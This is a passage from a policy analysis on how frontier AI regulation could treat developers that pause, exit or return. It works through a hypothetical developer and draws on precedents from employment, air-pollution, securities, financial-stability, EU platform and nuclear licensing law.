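| a large training run | within a week of the decision, and at least 30 days before the start |
| putting a stored model back into use | at least 14 days before |
| selling or transferring weights | at least 14 days before, from both seller and buyer |
| acquiring a large cluster | within a week of signing the contract |

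The 30 days are about as long as the shortest training run the regulator is likely to see, so it would have about two months between the notice and the end of training. The 14 days are a guess at how long officials need to read an updated safety framework. Developers will object that a competitor could release a similar model in that time, and the regulator should be able to shorten the period if it proves too long in practice.

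The notice should state the planned compute, the start date, where the training will take place and what has changed since the developer became inactive. Incident reporting and the other duties of an active developer would resume on the day of the notice, and the developer would have to publish an updated safety framework before training began. New developers may need a grace period to write their first framework, but a returning developer has written one before and can schedule training for after the update is ready.

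Fees should stop while a developer is inactive and resume in the month it gives notice of its return. If the yearly fee is $1 million and an inactive developer gives notice in October, it pays $250,000 for that year. There should be no special charge for returning, since that would give the developer a reason to delay its notice.

Suppose that Northmere stores its model in May 2031 instead of deleting it, and becomes inactive on 1 June.

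| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 April to 2 May 2032 | Northmere files its yearly confirmation |
| 10 January 2033 | its board approves a large run and reserves computers from 1 March |
| 17 January 2033 | last day to give notice |
| 16 February 2033 | earliest start if it gave notice on 17 January |
| 1 March 2033 | training begins, after Northmere publishes a new safety framework |

If the board cancels the run on 1 February, Northmere withdraws its notice, declares that it used no compute and becomes inactive again. Its entry still shows June 2031. If Northmere had instead begun training in December 2032 and given notice only in January, it would owe the December fee and a penalty for the missing notice, and would have to complete a new lookback period before becoming inactive again.

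## Preventing pauses taken to escape duties

Inactive status saves a developer money, so some developers may rearrange their business to qualify for it or to stay below a regulatory threshold. They could time their activity around the regulator's tests, divide it among affiliates, or transfer models and machines to another company. No frontier AI regime has run long enough to show how common this will be. Employment, securities and air pollution law offer better evidence, because some firms in those fields have made considerable efforts to avoid a regulated category, while many others have not.

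### Firms that stop just short

A French firm takes on many new duties when it reaches 50 employees. It must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll, form a health and safety committee, and send the government details of its employment contracts every month. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses French firms' tax records from 1995 to 2007 to measure how employers responded.

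The number of firms normally falls smoothly as firm size rises, along a curve called a power law. The three economists estimated this curve for French manufacturers and found more firms than it predicts just below 50 employees, a sharp drop at 50, and fewer than it predicts from there up to about 58. Beyond that, the curve resumed at a lower level. They calculated that the duties affected firms about as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour would.

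Firms also stayed just below the threshold for longer than chance would explain. Of firms with 49 employees, 12 per cent had the same number two years running, compared with 4 per cent of firms with 47 and 2 per cent of firms with 52. The pattern held even among firms that had employed 50 or more people in the previous five years. These firms had presumably already paid to set up their works councils, so the continuing costs must have mattered. A frontier developer likewise has more reason to avoid a yearly audit than to avoid a safety framework it has already written.

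Some of the work continued in forms that the threshold did not count. Yearly hours per worker rose from about 1,650 to 1,710 just below 50 employees. Some owners may also have split their companies, since the break at 50 was less pronounced when Garicano and colleagues counted all of a group's subsidiaries as one firm. However, stand-alone firms showed the break too.

Gao, Wu and Zimmerman found similar behaviour among American listed companies in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009). Companies were exempt from a costly rule on internal financial controls if outside investors held less than $75 million worth of their shares. Compared with a control group, companies that stayed below this level invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and released more bad news, all of which can hold down the value of those shares.

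Thresholds do not always have such visible effects. Garicano and colleagues note that studies of Italy, Portugal, Sri Lanka and India found that firms grew more slowly just below a threshold, but the overall distribution of firm sizes barely changed. They suggest that uneven enforcement, overlapping rules or poor data may explain the difference.

### "Once in, always in"

The US Clean Air Act sorts industrial plants by how much hazardous pollution they can emit. A plant is a major source if it can emit at least 10 tons a year of a single listed pollutant, or 25 tons of any combination. Every other plant is an area source. Major sources must match the best-performing plants in their industry, while area sources usually face looser standards and in some industries none.

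Complying with the standards for major sources can bring a plant's emissions below the threshold. EPA (2023) gives the example of a standard that cuts a plant's emissions to 1 ton a year. The plant could then claim to be an area source, stop following the standard and raise its emissions to 9.9 tons.

In May 1995 John Seitz, who ran the agency's air standards office, closed this route in a memorandum. A plant could become an area source only until the first date it had to comply with a standard for major sources. After that, the standard applied to it permanently, however little it emitted. The policy was meant to make the reductions last and became known as "once in, always in". It applied to each standard separately, so if complying with one standard had brought a plant below the thresholds, the plant did not count as major when the agency issued another.

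In 2007 EPA proposed letting plants leave at any time. Supporters argued that the deadline discouraged voluntary cuts, and opponents expected plants to relax their controls. The agency never adopted the proposal. On 25 January 2018, William Wehrum, the head of its air office, withdrew the 1995 policy in a memorandum. He reasoned that Congress had defined major sources by their emissions and had set no time limit. EPA's *Reclassification of Major Sources as Area Sources Under Section 112* (2020) made this a formal rule, allowing a plant to leave "at any time" once its potential emissions fall below the thresholds.

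The agency proposed a compromise in 2023. A plant could still leave, but it would have to keep its existing controls or use others that worked as well. Both the agency and private citizens could enforce that requirement in federal court. Plants that had left since January 2018 would have had three years to comply.

EPA adopted only a narrow version of this plan. Under its *Review of Final Rule Reclassification of Major Sources as Area Sources* (2024), plants subject to certain standards for seven long-lasting pollutants, including mercury and dioxins, had to keep meeting those standards even if they became area sources. The rule covered only future exits, because bringing back plants that had already left raised difficult questions about deadlines.

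Congress cancelled the rule in *Public Law 119-20* (2025), which President Trump signed on 20 June. The procedure it used bars an agency from issuing substantially the same rule again without new legislation. EPA restored the 2020 wording in a rule published on 2 January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Once In Always In Guidance for Major Sources*. EPA's *Congressional Review Act Revocation of 2024 Review of Final Rule Reclassification* (2025) estimates the savings at $65.5 million a year.

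The "once in, always in" policy lasted almost 23 years, but because one official had set it by memorandum, another could end it by memorandum. A legislature that wants an AI exit rule to last should put its main terms in the statute.

### How many plants left

In 2020 the agency assumed that all of the roughly 2,700 eligible plants emitting less than 75 per cent of the threshold would leave within five years. By September 2023 only about 200, or 7 per cent, had left. Two years of the forecast period remained, but departures had slowed to between zero and two a month.

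Critics estimated how far pollution could rise if plants used the new freedom fully. Carbonell, Zakaria and Sarang, in *Pruitt's New Air Toxics Loophole*, studied 18 plants around Houston. Their higher estimate assumes that each plant's total emissions rise to 25 tons a year, and their lower one assumes that only its largest single pollutant rises, to 10 tons. The Environmental Integrity Project's *New Report Shows Rollback of Federal Air Pollution Control Rule* covers 12 plants in the Midwest.

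| Estimate | Plants | Tons a year before | Tons a year if every plant used the exit fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbonell and colleagues, higher | 18 | 183 | 450 |
| Carbonell and colleagues, lower | 18 | 183 | 273 |
| Environmental Integrity Project | 12 | 61 | 270 |

These figures show what the rule allowed, and Carbonell and colleagues call their results illustrative. The agency had seen no change in emissions at the plants that left and thought they were unlikely to have removed their equipment. But it had no information on whether emissions had risen at any individual plant. The Environmental Integrity Project objected that even the largest polluters seldom measure their hazardous emissions and that plants would monitor less after leaving. The lack of reported increases is therefore weak evidence that emissions did not rise.

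Perhaps few plants left because they had already paid for their equipment and would have saved only its running costs. A French firm, by contrast, could avoid all the duties by not hiring one more person.

Successful frontier developers are unlikely to stop training just to escape these duties. With a 24-month lookback period, a developer must go two years without a large training run before it saves anything. If its revenue is $600 million a year and its duties cost $2 million a year, as in the earlier examples, a pause that lowered revenue by just 1 per cent would lose it $6 million a year. A regulator should expect most avoidance from developers slightly above a threshold, because they can get below it much more cheaply.

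### Suspending a duty or ending it

US securities law treats some exits as temporary. A company that has sold securities in a registered public offering must file regular reports under section 15(d) of the Securities Exchange Act. The law suspends this duty in any later financial year that begins with fewer than 300 recorded holders of those securities. If a subsequent year begins with 300 or more, the duty revives, and the company must file an annual report on the year that has just ended, even though the duty was suspended during that year.

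Other companies must register because of their size. Section 12(g) generally requires registration when a company has more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 shareholders of record or 500 who are not accredited investors. Accredited investors are mostly wealthy people and institutions. When the number of shareholders of record falls below 300, the company can file a certificate that terminates its registration, normally after 90 days. Banks have different thresholds. A company that owes reports under both sections must satisfy the exit rules of both.

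Suppose a company has 280 holders of record in January 2027 and 310 a year later. If the law had only suspended its reporting duty, the company must start reporting again in 2028. If the company had terminated its registration and had no other reporting duty, it need not register again until it reaches the much higher entry threshold.

An AI law could suspend a developer's large-tier duties for three years after it leaves the tier before terminating them. With the thresholds suggested earlier, a developer would return to the large tier at $400 million of revenue during the suspension and at $500 million afterwards, so a brief dip in revenue would gain it little. The drawback is that two developers with revenue of $450 million could have different duties because of their histories, but any buffer between the entry and exit thresholds has that effect.

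### Countermeasures and their drawbacks

Counting affiliates together makes it harder to escape duties by dividing a business. The Clean Air Act adds up emissions from adjoining sites under common control, and the state AI laws add up affiliates' revenue. The Texas Tribune's *How Texas polluters classify big facilities as smaller ones* (2024) describes a case under a different air programme, in which a company called ITC had a permit for one group of chemical tanks to emit 24.9 tons a year, when the threshold was 25. A state reviewer thought ITC appeared to be evading federal law by dividing one major facility among several minor permits.

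Counting affiliates can make a law too broad, as with the supermarket group that once trained a model. The law could avoid this by counting compute across the whole group but revenue only from affiliates that fund, train, hold or sell frontier models. The regulator would then have to trace money between affiliates, which is harder than reading the group's accounts.

Counting a model's cumulative compute, as the state laws do, can also stop a developer from splitting one model's training between affiliates. But an unrelated start-up that downloads a finished frontier model and spends 10^22 operations adapting it would also have a model above the threshold, despite having done almost none of the training. To avoid this, the law could count inherited compute only for companies that are affiliated with the original developer, work under contract for it, or add a substantial amount of training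 themselves.

Developers' notices of their plans help a regulator tell a pause from a real ending, but only if developers file them. Plants that left the major category had 15 days to notify EPA, which found that some never did. EPA proposed that no exit take effect until the plant had filed. Some commenters objected that a missing form could then override a valid state permit, and EPA postponed the change. The state AI laws have no such permits, so an AI law could more easily keep developers covered until they file.

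Restarting the lookback period after every qualifying run removes the reward for a short pause. This can be harsh, because a single run in month 23 of 24 cancels almost two years of inactivity. It also gives a developer near the end of the period a reason to delay its next run by a few weeks. A law could require 24 months of inactivity for a first exit and 36 months for any developer that had returned within three years of its last exit. That would also burden developers that returned for honest reasons, such as finding a new investor.

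A regulator can also look at what a company is able to do. Air pollution law counts a plant's potential emissions, meaning the most it could emit given its design and any enforceable limits. EPA expects such a limit to identify the equipment it covers, set a time period and include a way to check compliance. An AI law could likewise treat a developer with a large cluster as active unless the developer accepted an enforceable limit, such as no training run above 10^25 operations in a year, checked against the cluster's job logs. But this test would burden developers that own clusters, since they also use them to serve customers, and it would miss developers that rent computing power.

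An anti-avoidance clause covers arrangements the drafter did not foresee. Under SEC rules, a company counting its shareholders can usually treat a broker that holds shares for many clients as one holder. But the company must count the clients instead if it knows, or has reason to know, that the arrangement exists mainly to avoid the reporting duties. An AI law could likewise disregard a transfer or division made mainly to escape coverage.

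Companies will object that purpose is hard to prove and that a vague clause makes planning difficult. Both objections are strongest for delays, because a developer that postpones a run may be waiting for chips, for money or for its lookback period to end. Transfers and divisions leave contracts and board papers that a regulator can read, so the clause should cover them and leave delays to the lookback period. The regulator could also offer advance rulings to companies planning an ordinary sale or merger.

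### When permanent status removes the incentive to reduce risk

Making oversight permanent would stop companies from pausing to escape their duties, but it may also discourage them from becoming safer. In *Chairman Capito Votes to Repeal Biden Era Rule*, published by her office, Senator Capito argued that the 2024 air rule would remove "a major incentive" for industries to reduce emissions. The rule was narrower than a return to "once in, always in", since plants could still become area sources and had to keep meeting only certain standards.

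Suppose a developer earns $500,000 a year from an old model's last customer, and its duties cost $2 million a year. If deleting the weights ends the duties, the developer gains $1.5 million a year by deleting them. If the duties continue regardless, deletion costs it $500,000 a year, so it will keep the weights. Permanent status therefore removes the incentive to reduce risk in cases where doing so would otherwise end a developer's duties and save it more than it gave up.

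Where exit depends on revenue, permanent status does not remove an incentive to make models safer, because earning less does not make a model safer. It may still impose duties that serve no purpose. Permanence can also be right when the duty itself keeps the danger low. If a plant emits 1 ton a year only because a standard requires filters, releasing it from the standard would not reward any new reduction and may lead the operator to turn the filters off. Similarly, a developer whose weights are safe only because the law requires strong security may weaken that security once released from the duty.

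The air case provides little evidence on how strong the incentive is. The 2,700 plants in EPA's forecast already emitted less than 75 per cent of the threshold, so they could have left without cutting emissions further. EPA did not report how many of the 200 plants that left had reduced their pollution to qualify.

During the debate over the air rules, some groups proposed allowing plants to leave only if they had prevented pollution at its source or removed equipment. An AI law could likewise allow full exit only after a change that is hard to reverse, such as deleting the weights and giving up the cluster. A developer that had only stopped training could be listed as inactive but would stay on the register. Developers would then have a reason to delete old models and little to gain from a pause, provided the regulator could confirm that no copy remained.

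## Deciding who approves an exit and on what evidence

Someone has to confirm that a developer meets the exit test, unless the law releases it without asking anyone. A drafter can choose from four procedures:

| Procedure | Who has to prove what | If the regulator says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exit | nobody, unless a dispute arises later | the developer leaves |
| Exit on notice | the developer states that it qualifies, and the regulator must find a reason to object | the developer leaves when the objection period ends |
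| Exit on application | the developer must show that it qualifies | the developer stays |
| Periodic review | the regulator must gather evidence and decide | the developer stays |

Automatic exit works well when it depends on a figure that someone else already checks, such as audited revenue. However, a developer may apply the test wrongly and the regulator may never find out, which is a weakness of the revenue test in the state AI laws.

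Exit on notice at least ensures that the regulator receives a document. Under US securities law, for example, the certificate that ends a company's registration takes effect after 90 days unless the SEC finds it untrue. But a small office may let the period run out without reading the file. The period should therefore start only when the file is complete. The regulator should have ten working days to list anything missing, so that it can't stall by never calling a file complete.

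When developers must apply to exit, the usual problem is delay. The EU AI Act, for example, sets no deadline for answering a reassessment request. A law could treat a regulator's failure to answer within 90 days as a refusal, which would keep the developer covered but let it appeal.

Periodic review helps a developer that lacks the staff to argue its own case. However, the reviews can become a formality, or their results can depend on who holds office.

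The earlier cost test helps to decide what silence should mean. Suppose that a share s of the developers waiting for an overdue answer do not in fact qualify. Keeping a duty in force for all of them is worthwhile when

s × p × L > C

where p is now the cut in an unqualified developer's annual chance of an incident, and L and C are still the loss and the duty's yearly cost. If one applicant in five does not qualify and L is $1 billion, a full set of duties costing $2 million has to lower that chance by more than one in 100. A duty to guard stored weights that costs $100,000 has to lower it by only one in 2,000. Silence could therefore end the yearly audit but leave the security duty in force.

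### The yearly review of large financial firms

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, made up mainly of the heads of US financial regulators. The council can place an insurer or other nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress or activities could threaten the financial system. It designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential for supervision in 2013 and MetLife in 2014, and all four had been released by October 2018.

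The Financial Stability Oversight Council must review each designation at least once a year. Cancelling one takes two-thirds of the voting members then serving, including the chair (Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2016), the same majority needed to make one. With ten members, either decision needs seven votes, so a company keeps its current status, designated or not, if the members split five to five on whether it is dangerous.

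Under the council's proposed new guidance (Federal Register, 2026), a company can meet staff, submit evidence and get comments on proposed changes before making them. The council was still working on a final version in July 2026, according to the Treasury Department. If a company contests its designation, the council votes and must answer the company's main arguments in writing. The company can also have a hearing every five years. The council expects to release a company that has dealt with the risks named in the original decision, unless new risks have appeared. An AI regulator that designates developers individually should likewise explain its reasons in enough detail for a developer to know what to change.

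### How four firms left

| Firm | Release | Change in size | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | June 2016, unanimous vote | assets fell by over 50% | it sold most of its business |
| MetLife | March 2016, court ruling | shrank by nearly 20% through a later spin-off | flaws in the original decision |
| AIG | September 2017, by 6 votes to 3 | shrank by about 10% | a smaller business and a new analysis |
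| Prudential | October 2018, unanimous vote | assets grew by 17% | a new analysis and changes in state supervision |

GE Capital had been the largest US issuer of commercial paper, a form of short-term borrowing, with $43 billion outstanding. By spring 2016 it had cut this to $5 billion, sold about $272 billion of assets and given up both its US banks. The council's staff had been discussing these plans with the company since early 2015, and the council voted 89 days after the company's formal request. It consulted three of the company's regulators and counted only completed sales in its adjusted figures. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial reform, called the release proof that the law was working in its statement *FSOC’s De-designation of GE Capital as a Systemically Important Nonbank* (2016).

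MetLife went to court, and the judge found that the council had broken its own guidelines by not analysing how vulnerable the insurer was to financial distress, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016). The ruling was about how the council reached its decision, so it was not evidence that MetLife had become safer. The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018, after President Trump's appointees had taken control of the council.

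AIG's release was the most disputed at the time. In 2014 and 2015 the Financial Stability Oversight Council had found too little change to justify a release, as senators Warren and Whitehouse (2017) pointed out in a letter of protest. By 2017 AIG had reduced its debt and sold its aircraft-leasing and mortgage-insurance businesses. But the council also relied on a new analysis of how many customers would cash in their policies if AIG got into trouble. If fewer did, AIG would have to sell fewer assets in a hurry and would do less damage to markets.

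Dechert's *And Then There Was One* (2017) reports that three council members voted against releasing AIG. One of them, Martin Gruenberg, argued that nothing had materially changed since 2013, according to Banking and Finance Law Daily (2017). Another, Mel Watt, objected that the council had never separately assessed whether AIG's activities were a threat.

Watt also disputed whether six votes met the two-thirds threshold. A tenth member had recused himself, and six votes are two-thirds of nine members but only 60 per cent of ten. Tracy (2017), in *Regulators Disagreed Sharply on Freeing AIG of Federal Oversight*, reports Watt's complaint that the chair, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin, had decided alone that six votes were enough and then put that ruling to a simple majority vote. An AI law that gives exit decisions to a board should specify whether recused members count when calculating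 the required majority.

### Did the releases come too easily?

Prudential's exit is the hardest of the four to defend. The company's assets grew from $709 billion to $832 billion between 2012 and 2017, and the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2018) acknowledged that parts of its business had not changed materially. The council again relied on a new analysis of customer withdrawals, and it also cited New Jersey's new powers to supervise the whole group.

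In *The Last SIFI*, Kress argues that Prudential's release was illegal. The council's procedures told it to focus on material changes since the last review, but he thinks it only changed its mind about its 2013 decision. He also criticizes the council's evidence. It used customer withdrawals from AIG during the 2008 crisis as a guide, although an $85 billion government rescue had reassured those customers. It also used insurers that failed in the early 1990s, which were small and failed in calm markets. In 2017 the council had cited AIG's low score on SRISK, a measure of how much capital a firm would lack after a market crash. A year later it dismissed Prudential's score, which was the third highest of any US financial company.

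The Financial Stability Oversight Council voted unanimously to release Prudential from its designation. Even Watt supported the release in the council's *Prudential Financial Inc Member Views* (2018). When the council announced the decision, Mnuchin said that a detailed analysis had shown no significant risk to financial stability, according to Insurance Journal's *Treasury Erases ‘Too-Big-to-Fail’ Label on Prudential* (2018). Prudential argued that the 2013 analysis had been wrong from the start. Lofchie, in *FSOC Rescinds SIFI Determination from Prudential Financial*, went further and wanted Congress to repeal the power to designate because the standards for using it were too open-ended.

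Kress overstates his case when he writes that the council identified no material reduction in risk. Prudential's long-term debt had fallen by 31 per cent, and its assets, excluding those in separate customer accounts, had fallen from 11.6 to 9.7 times its equity. His complaint about SRISK is stronger, because AIG and Prudential are both insurers and the council used the measure only when the result favoured release.

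A regulator should be able to correct a mistake. If the 2013 decision on Prudential was wrong, keeping it would have left the company paying compliance costs that it put at $135 million a year. But new officials could easily claim to be correcting a mistake in order to release a company that has done nothing to reduce its risk. An AI law should therefore treat changed facts and an error in the original decision as separate grounds for release. To release a company because of an error, the regulator should have to identify the error and publish the evidence for it.

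### Facebook Marketplace

The EU's Digital Markets Act separates these grounds. It places special duties on "gatekeepers", large companies whose platforms connect businesses with consumers. Under Article 4, the European Commission can reconsider a designation if the facts have changed substantially, or if the designation relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. A company can request reconsideration at any time, and the Commission must review gatekeepers at least every three years. The second ground covers flawed information but not a new opinion about the same facts, so a release like Prudential's would be harder to justify.

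The Commission designated Facebook Marketplace, Meta's service for buying and selling goods, in September 2023. The Act presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Meta asked for reconsideration on 5 March 2024, two days before its duties began to apply, and took further steps to stop businesses from selling to consumers on Marketplace. On 23 April 2025 the Commission released the service after finding that it had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024. Meta remained a gatekeeper for Facebook, Instagram and other services.

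The decision took more than 13 months, and Article 4 sets no deadline. But the test was a number the Commission could examine, and the release was easier to explain than Prudential's. However, Meta controls much of what determines that number. If it relaxed its checks and business users returned, it would have to notify the Commission within two months of meeting the thresholds again. The Commission would depend on Meta to count those users honestly.

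### The evidence file

An AI developer that wants to leave completely has more to prove than Meta did, and much of it consists of things that did not happen. Its file should cover five subjects:

| What the developer submits | What the regulator can check | What rests on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| logs of all training in the lookback period | cloud providers' job records; electricity use at its own sites | that no logs are missing |
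| an account of all computing power owned or rented, and its use | invoices; chip inventories | that the list of sites and providers is complete |
| the location of every known copy of the weights, with dates of any deletions | the listed servers; confirmations from former partners | that no other copy exists |
| services still running | whether anyone can buy access; customers' contracts | that its own staff have stopped using the model |
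| plans | budgets, board minutes and reservations of computers | intentions that nobody has written down |

The compute account can sometimes settle the question of training without the logs. The most that a group of chips can do is

N × r × t

where N is the number of chips, r is the rated speed of each in operations per second, and t is the time in seconds. Suppose that invoices show a developer had 1,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations per second, throughout a 24-month lookback period. They could have performed at most 6.3 × 10^25 operations, even if they had run at full speed every day and never served a customer. The developer could not have trained a new frontier model on them. It could still have improved an old one, and the calculation fails if it rented more chips from a provider it left off the list. The regulator should therefore put the question to the large cloud providers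 directly.

A developer with more computing power than this would have to rely on its logs, which it could rewrite before applying to exit. To let the regulator detect such changes, the developer could file a digital fingerprint of the logs every quarter. This is a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the logs. The regulator still couldn't use it to detect logs that were false when the developer made them.

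Deletion of the weights is harder to verify, because no inspection can prove that no copy remains. If the law required such proof, no developer could ever exit. It could instead require a proper search, with a list of everyone who had access, written confirmation from each outside holder, and a signed statement from the head of security. A developer that later found a forgotten backup and promptly reported it should have to delete it but should not face a penalty.

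Outsiders can easily check whether a company is selling access to a model, but not whether it is using the model internally. From July 2029 to May 2031, Northmere's engineers used its model every day, although anyone trying to buy access would have found none for sale. Computing records might reveal such use, since a model in regular use needs powerful chips, and employees could also report it.

The regulator should list in its decision which facts it verified and which it accepted on the developer's word. If someone later questioned the exit, officials would know which facts to check first.

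### Partial exit and publication

The amount of evidence in the file should depend on what the developer is asking for. Northmere's move out of the large tier in January 2030 depends only on revenue, so a notice with audited accounts should be enough. To leave altogether after it deletes the model in 2031, Northmere should have to submit an application with the full file.

The regulator should also be able to grant less than the developer requested, such as release for one model or a move to inactive status. The financial council could only keep a designation or cancel it. When the council released GE Capital, the company left consolidated supervision in the United States, although European regulators still supervised its foreign operations. With only these two choices, officials facing a close case risk either keeping full oversight of a company that no longer needs it or releasing one that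 still does.

Under its proposed guidance, the council would publish its reasons for releasing a company but generally not for keeping one. Publishing both would show whether it treats similar companies alike. In its explanation of the Prudential release, the council blacked out how much cash customers could withdraw on demand, a figure central to its argument. An AI regulator should withhold the location of weights and details of security, but it could safely publish the compute totals, the dates, the grounds for release and any dissenting votes. It should also announce the decision date in advance. According to a contributor to The Hill, the council gave less than 24 hours' public notice of the meeting at which it released AIG, although its own policy called for seven days.

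### Appeal and reversal

A company that the regulator refuses to release has good reason to sue, as MetLife did over its designation. Kress points out that hardly anyone has a similar reason to challenge a wrongful release. A competitor could sue, but its losses would probably be too small to justify the cost. Courts will therefore correct more wrongful refusals than wrongful releases, and a cautious regulator may learn that releasing a company is the safer choice.

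An AI law could reduce this imbalance by delaying each full exit for 30 days after publication. During that time, the state attorney general or an independent panel of scientists could ask a court or tribunal to review the decision. The delay would cost a developer that deserves release relatively little, about $164,000 if a full set of duties costs $2 million a year.

Reversal also needs its own procedure. To designate a released financial company again under the proposed guidance, the council would have to restart the process. It would have to give 60 days' notice before voting on a detailed study, hold two separate two-thirds votes, grant a hearing if the company wanted one, and compare costs and benefits. The council identified no company for designation between December 2019 and July 2024. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight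 Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) reports that the council's designations committee never met in that period, although the committee's charter required quarterly meetings. The council said other committees were monitoring risks, and the auditors found no failure by the council to carry out its legal duties.

A procedure that slow would not suit a developer that had lied about deleting its weights. If the regulator finds that the file was false or left out something important, it should be able to restore the developer's duties the same day and hold a hearing within 30 days. A developer that told the truth and later grew again should return through the ordinary entry test.

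## Deciding which duties outlast exit

A developer can stop training while customers or staff still use its models, while the weights are still on its disks, or while copies circulate in public. Residual duties are the obligations that continue after exit. No single end date suits all of them, because each guards against something different. With the 24-month lookback period suggested earlier, Northmere's duties might end as follows:

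| What ends the duty | Duties | Northmere's date |
|---|---|---|
| the last training run, plus the lookback period | quarterly affirmations, audits of the training programme | August 2029 |
| the last deployment | monitoring how customers use the model | June 2029 |
| deletion of the weights | weight security, access to the model for investigators | May 2031 |
| a fixed number of years | keeping records, penalties for past breaches | mostly 2034 to 2037 |
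| nothing the developer can do | reporting incidents it learns of, not punishing whistleblowers | none |

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act define deployment as making a model available to a third party, which leaves out internal use. Northmere should therefore keep assessing the risk from internal use until its engineers stop using the model in 2031.

### Incident reports

Looking for incidents and reporting them are separate duties. Looking costs money every month and makes the most sense while people are using the model. The EU's code of practice, a set of voluntary commitments that developers can sign to help show they comply with the AI Act, takes roughly this approach. Its full text, reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), defines monitoring after release as ending when the developer retires the model from the market.

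The duty to report incidents requires almost no work until one occurs, so it needs no end date. Suppose Northmere discovers in 2033 that a former partner kept a copy of its model and that someone used that copy in a cyberattack. Northmere should still have to tell the regulator, even though it deleted its own copies two years earlier.

A dormant company should also have to report every theft of its model weights as an incident, because a report that arrives after the harm gives nobody time to prepare. Under the California Legislature's act, a theft of weights is reportable only if it leads to death or injury, so a company that finds its stored weights stolen can wait until someone is hurt, and then has 15 days to report. The U.S. House of Representatives' bill covers any theft of frontier model weights and allows 72 hours. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*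 (2025) allows five days for a serious security breach such as a theft of weights.

### Weight security

California's act requires only large frontier developers to write and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights. Northmere leaves the large tier in January 2030 but keeps its weights until May 2031. For about 16 months, the act would not require it to protect them.

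The EU code instead requires signatories to protect a model until they publish its weights or securely delete them, according to Zacherl's text. It exempts a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This exemption is reasonable in principle, but a model can be weaker overall and still be better at one dangerous task, such as designing a pathogen. The code's commitment does not specify how to compare models with different strengths. An AI law could require a comparison for each dangerous capability and have the regulator confirm the result before the developer reduces the model's security.

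### What nuclear licensing offers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long dealt with companies that stop work and leave something hazardous behind. It licenses the possession of by-product material, meaning radioactive substances that hospitals, factories and laboratories use. A 1994 rule set a timetable for closing licensed sites (Federal Register, 1994), and the current version is in eCFR's *Expiration and termination of licenses and decommissioning of sites*.

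A licence holder must notify the NRC in writing within 60 days if its licence expires, if it decides to end its main activities permanently, or if it has carried out none of them for 24 months. It must then begin decommissioning, cleaning up the site until it is fit for release. If the work needs an approved plan, the holder has 12 months to submit one. It must finish within 24 months of starting, unless the NRC agrees to another schedule, and it must keep money set aside for the work. A separate contaminated building that has been unused for 24 months triggers the same duties, even if the rest of the site is in use.

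A licence holder's responsibility continues past the expiry date, because the licence still covers possession of the radioactive material until the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ends it in writing. Before that, the holder must certify what happened to all the material, show that the premises are clean, usually with a radiation survey, and hand over certain records.

Suppose Northmere stores its model at the end of May 2031 instead of deleting it. The model would have been idle for 24 months by the end of May 2033, so under a copy of the nuclear rule, Northmere would have to notify the regulator by 30 July that year. Northmere would then have to begin deleting the weights or, if deletion needed a plan, submit one by July 2034.

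Much of this would work for AI. Responsibility would depend on possession, so a developer couldn't end it by stopping work or letting a filing lapse. The rule for idle buildings could be extended to idle models, requiring an active developer to account for old weights it had forgotten. Ending responsibility in writing would also give the developer a document to show investors and buyers.

The final survey has no equivalent for a model, so an AI regulator would have to rely on the search and signed statements described earlier.

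The cleanup deadline also suits stored models poorly, because they are cheap to keep and may still be useful to researchers studying how older systems behaved or to investigators after an incident. After 24 idle months, a developer should therefore have to choose between deleting the model and keeping it securely under inactive status. A 1996 NRC letter lists possession-only licences among its special cases, so nuclear regulators have faced a similar problem.

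The NRC can also allow more time for short-lived radioactive material to decay. But nobody can calculate when a stored model will stop posing a risk, and the risk may grow if someone finds a better way to use its weights.

### How long to keep records

Current rules and proposals start the retention period at different moments. The table assumes that Northmere sold its model in Europe and signed the EU code, that the FRONTIER Act was in force, and that an incident occurred in March 2031.

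| Rule | What the developer keeps | For how long | Northmere's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | the full text of a report it published with redactions in October 2027 | five years | October 2032 |
| FRONTIER Act | reports of its yearly compliance audits | while it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years | June 2034 |
| EU code | incident records | five years from the incident or the document, whichever is later | March 2036 or later |
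| EU code | technical and safety documentation | at least ten years after the model goes on the market | October 2037 |

The U.S. House bill starts the five-year retention period for audit reports when deployment ends, which is better than starting it when the auditor signs. But the bill refers to "a frontier model of such developer" rather than the model the auditor examined, so a company that always has some frontier model on sale would have to keep its 2027 audit report forever. A company that uses its model only in-house could start the five years at once, because the bill does not count in-house use as deployment.

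The duty also falls on a "large frontier developer". Northmere's spending over 36 months drops below $1 billion during 2030, so it could argue that it may then destroy its audit reports, about four years early. A court might well disagree, but the bill could avoid the argument by applying the duty to any company that was large when it received the report.

The EU code's ten-year period has the opposite weakness. If Northmere had kept using its 2027 model until 2040, it could have discarded the documentation three years before it stopped. A better rule would require a developer to keep records until the later of ten years after release or five years after it deletes its last known copy of the model. For Northmere, these dates are October 2037 and May 2036, so it would keep its records until October 2037. An open investigation should extend the period.

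### Investigations and past breaches

Exit should not cancel penalties for what a developer did while the regime covered it. California's penalty applies to "a large frontier developer" that breaks certain rules. This most naturally means a company that was large at the time of the breach, but a company sued in 2030 over a false statement it made in 2029 could argue that it is no longer large. A drafter can prevent this dispute by adding a sentence that says size at the time of the breach counts.

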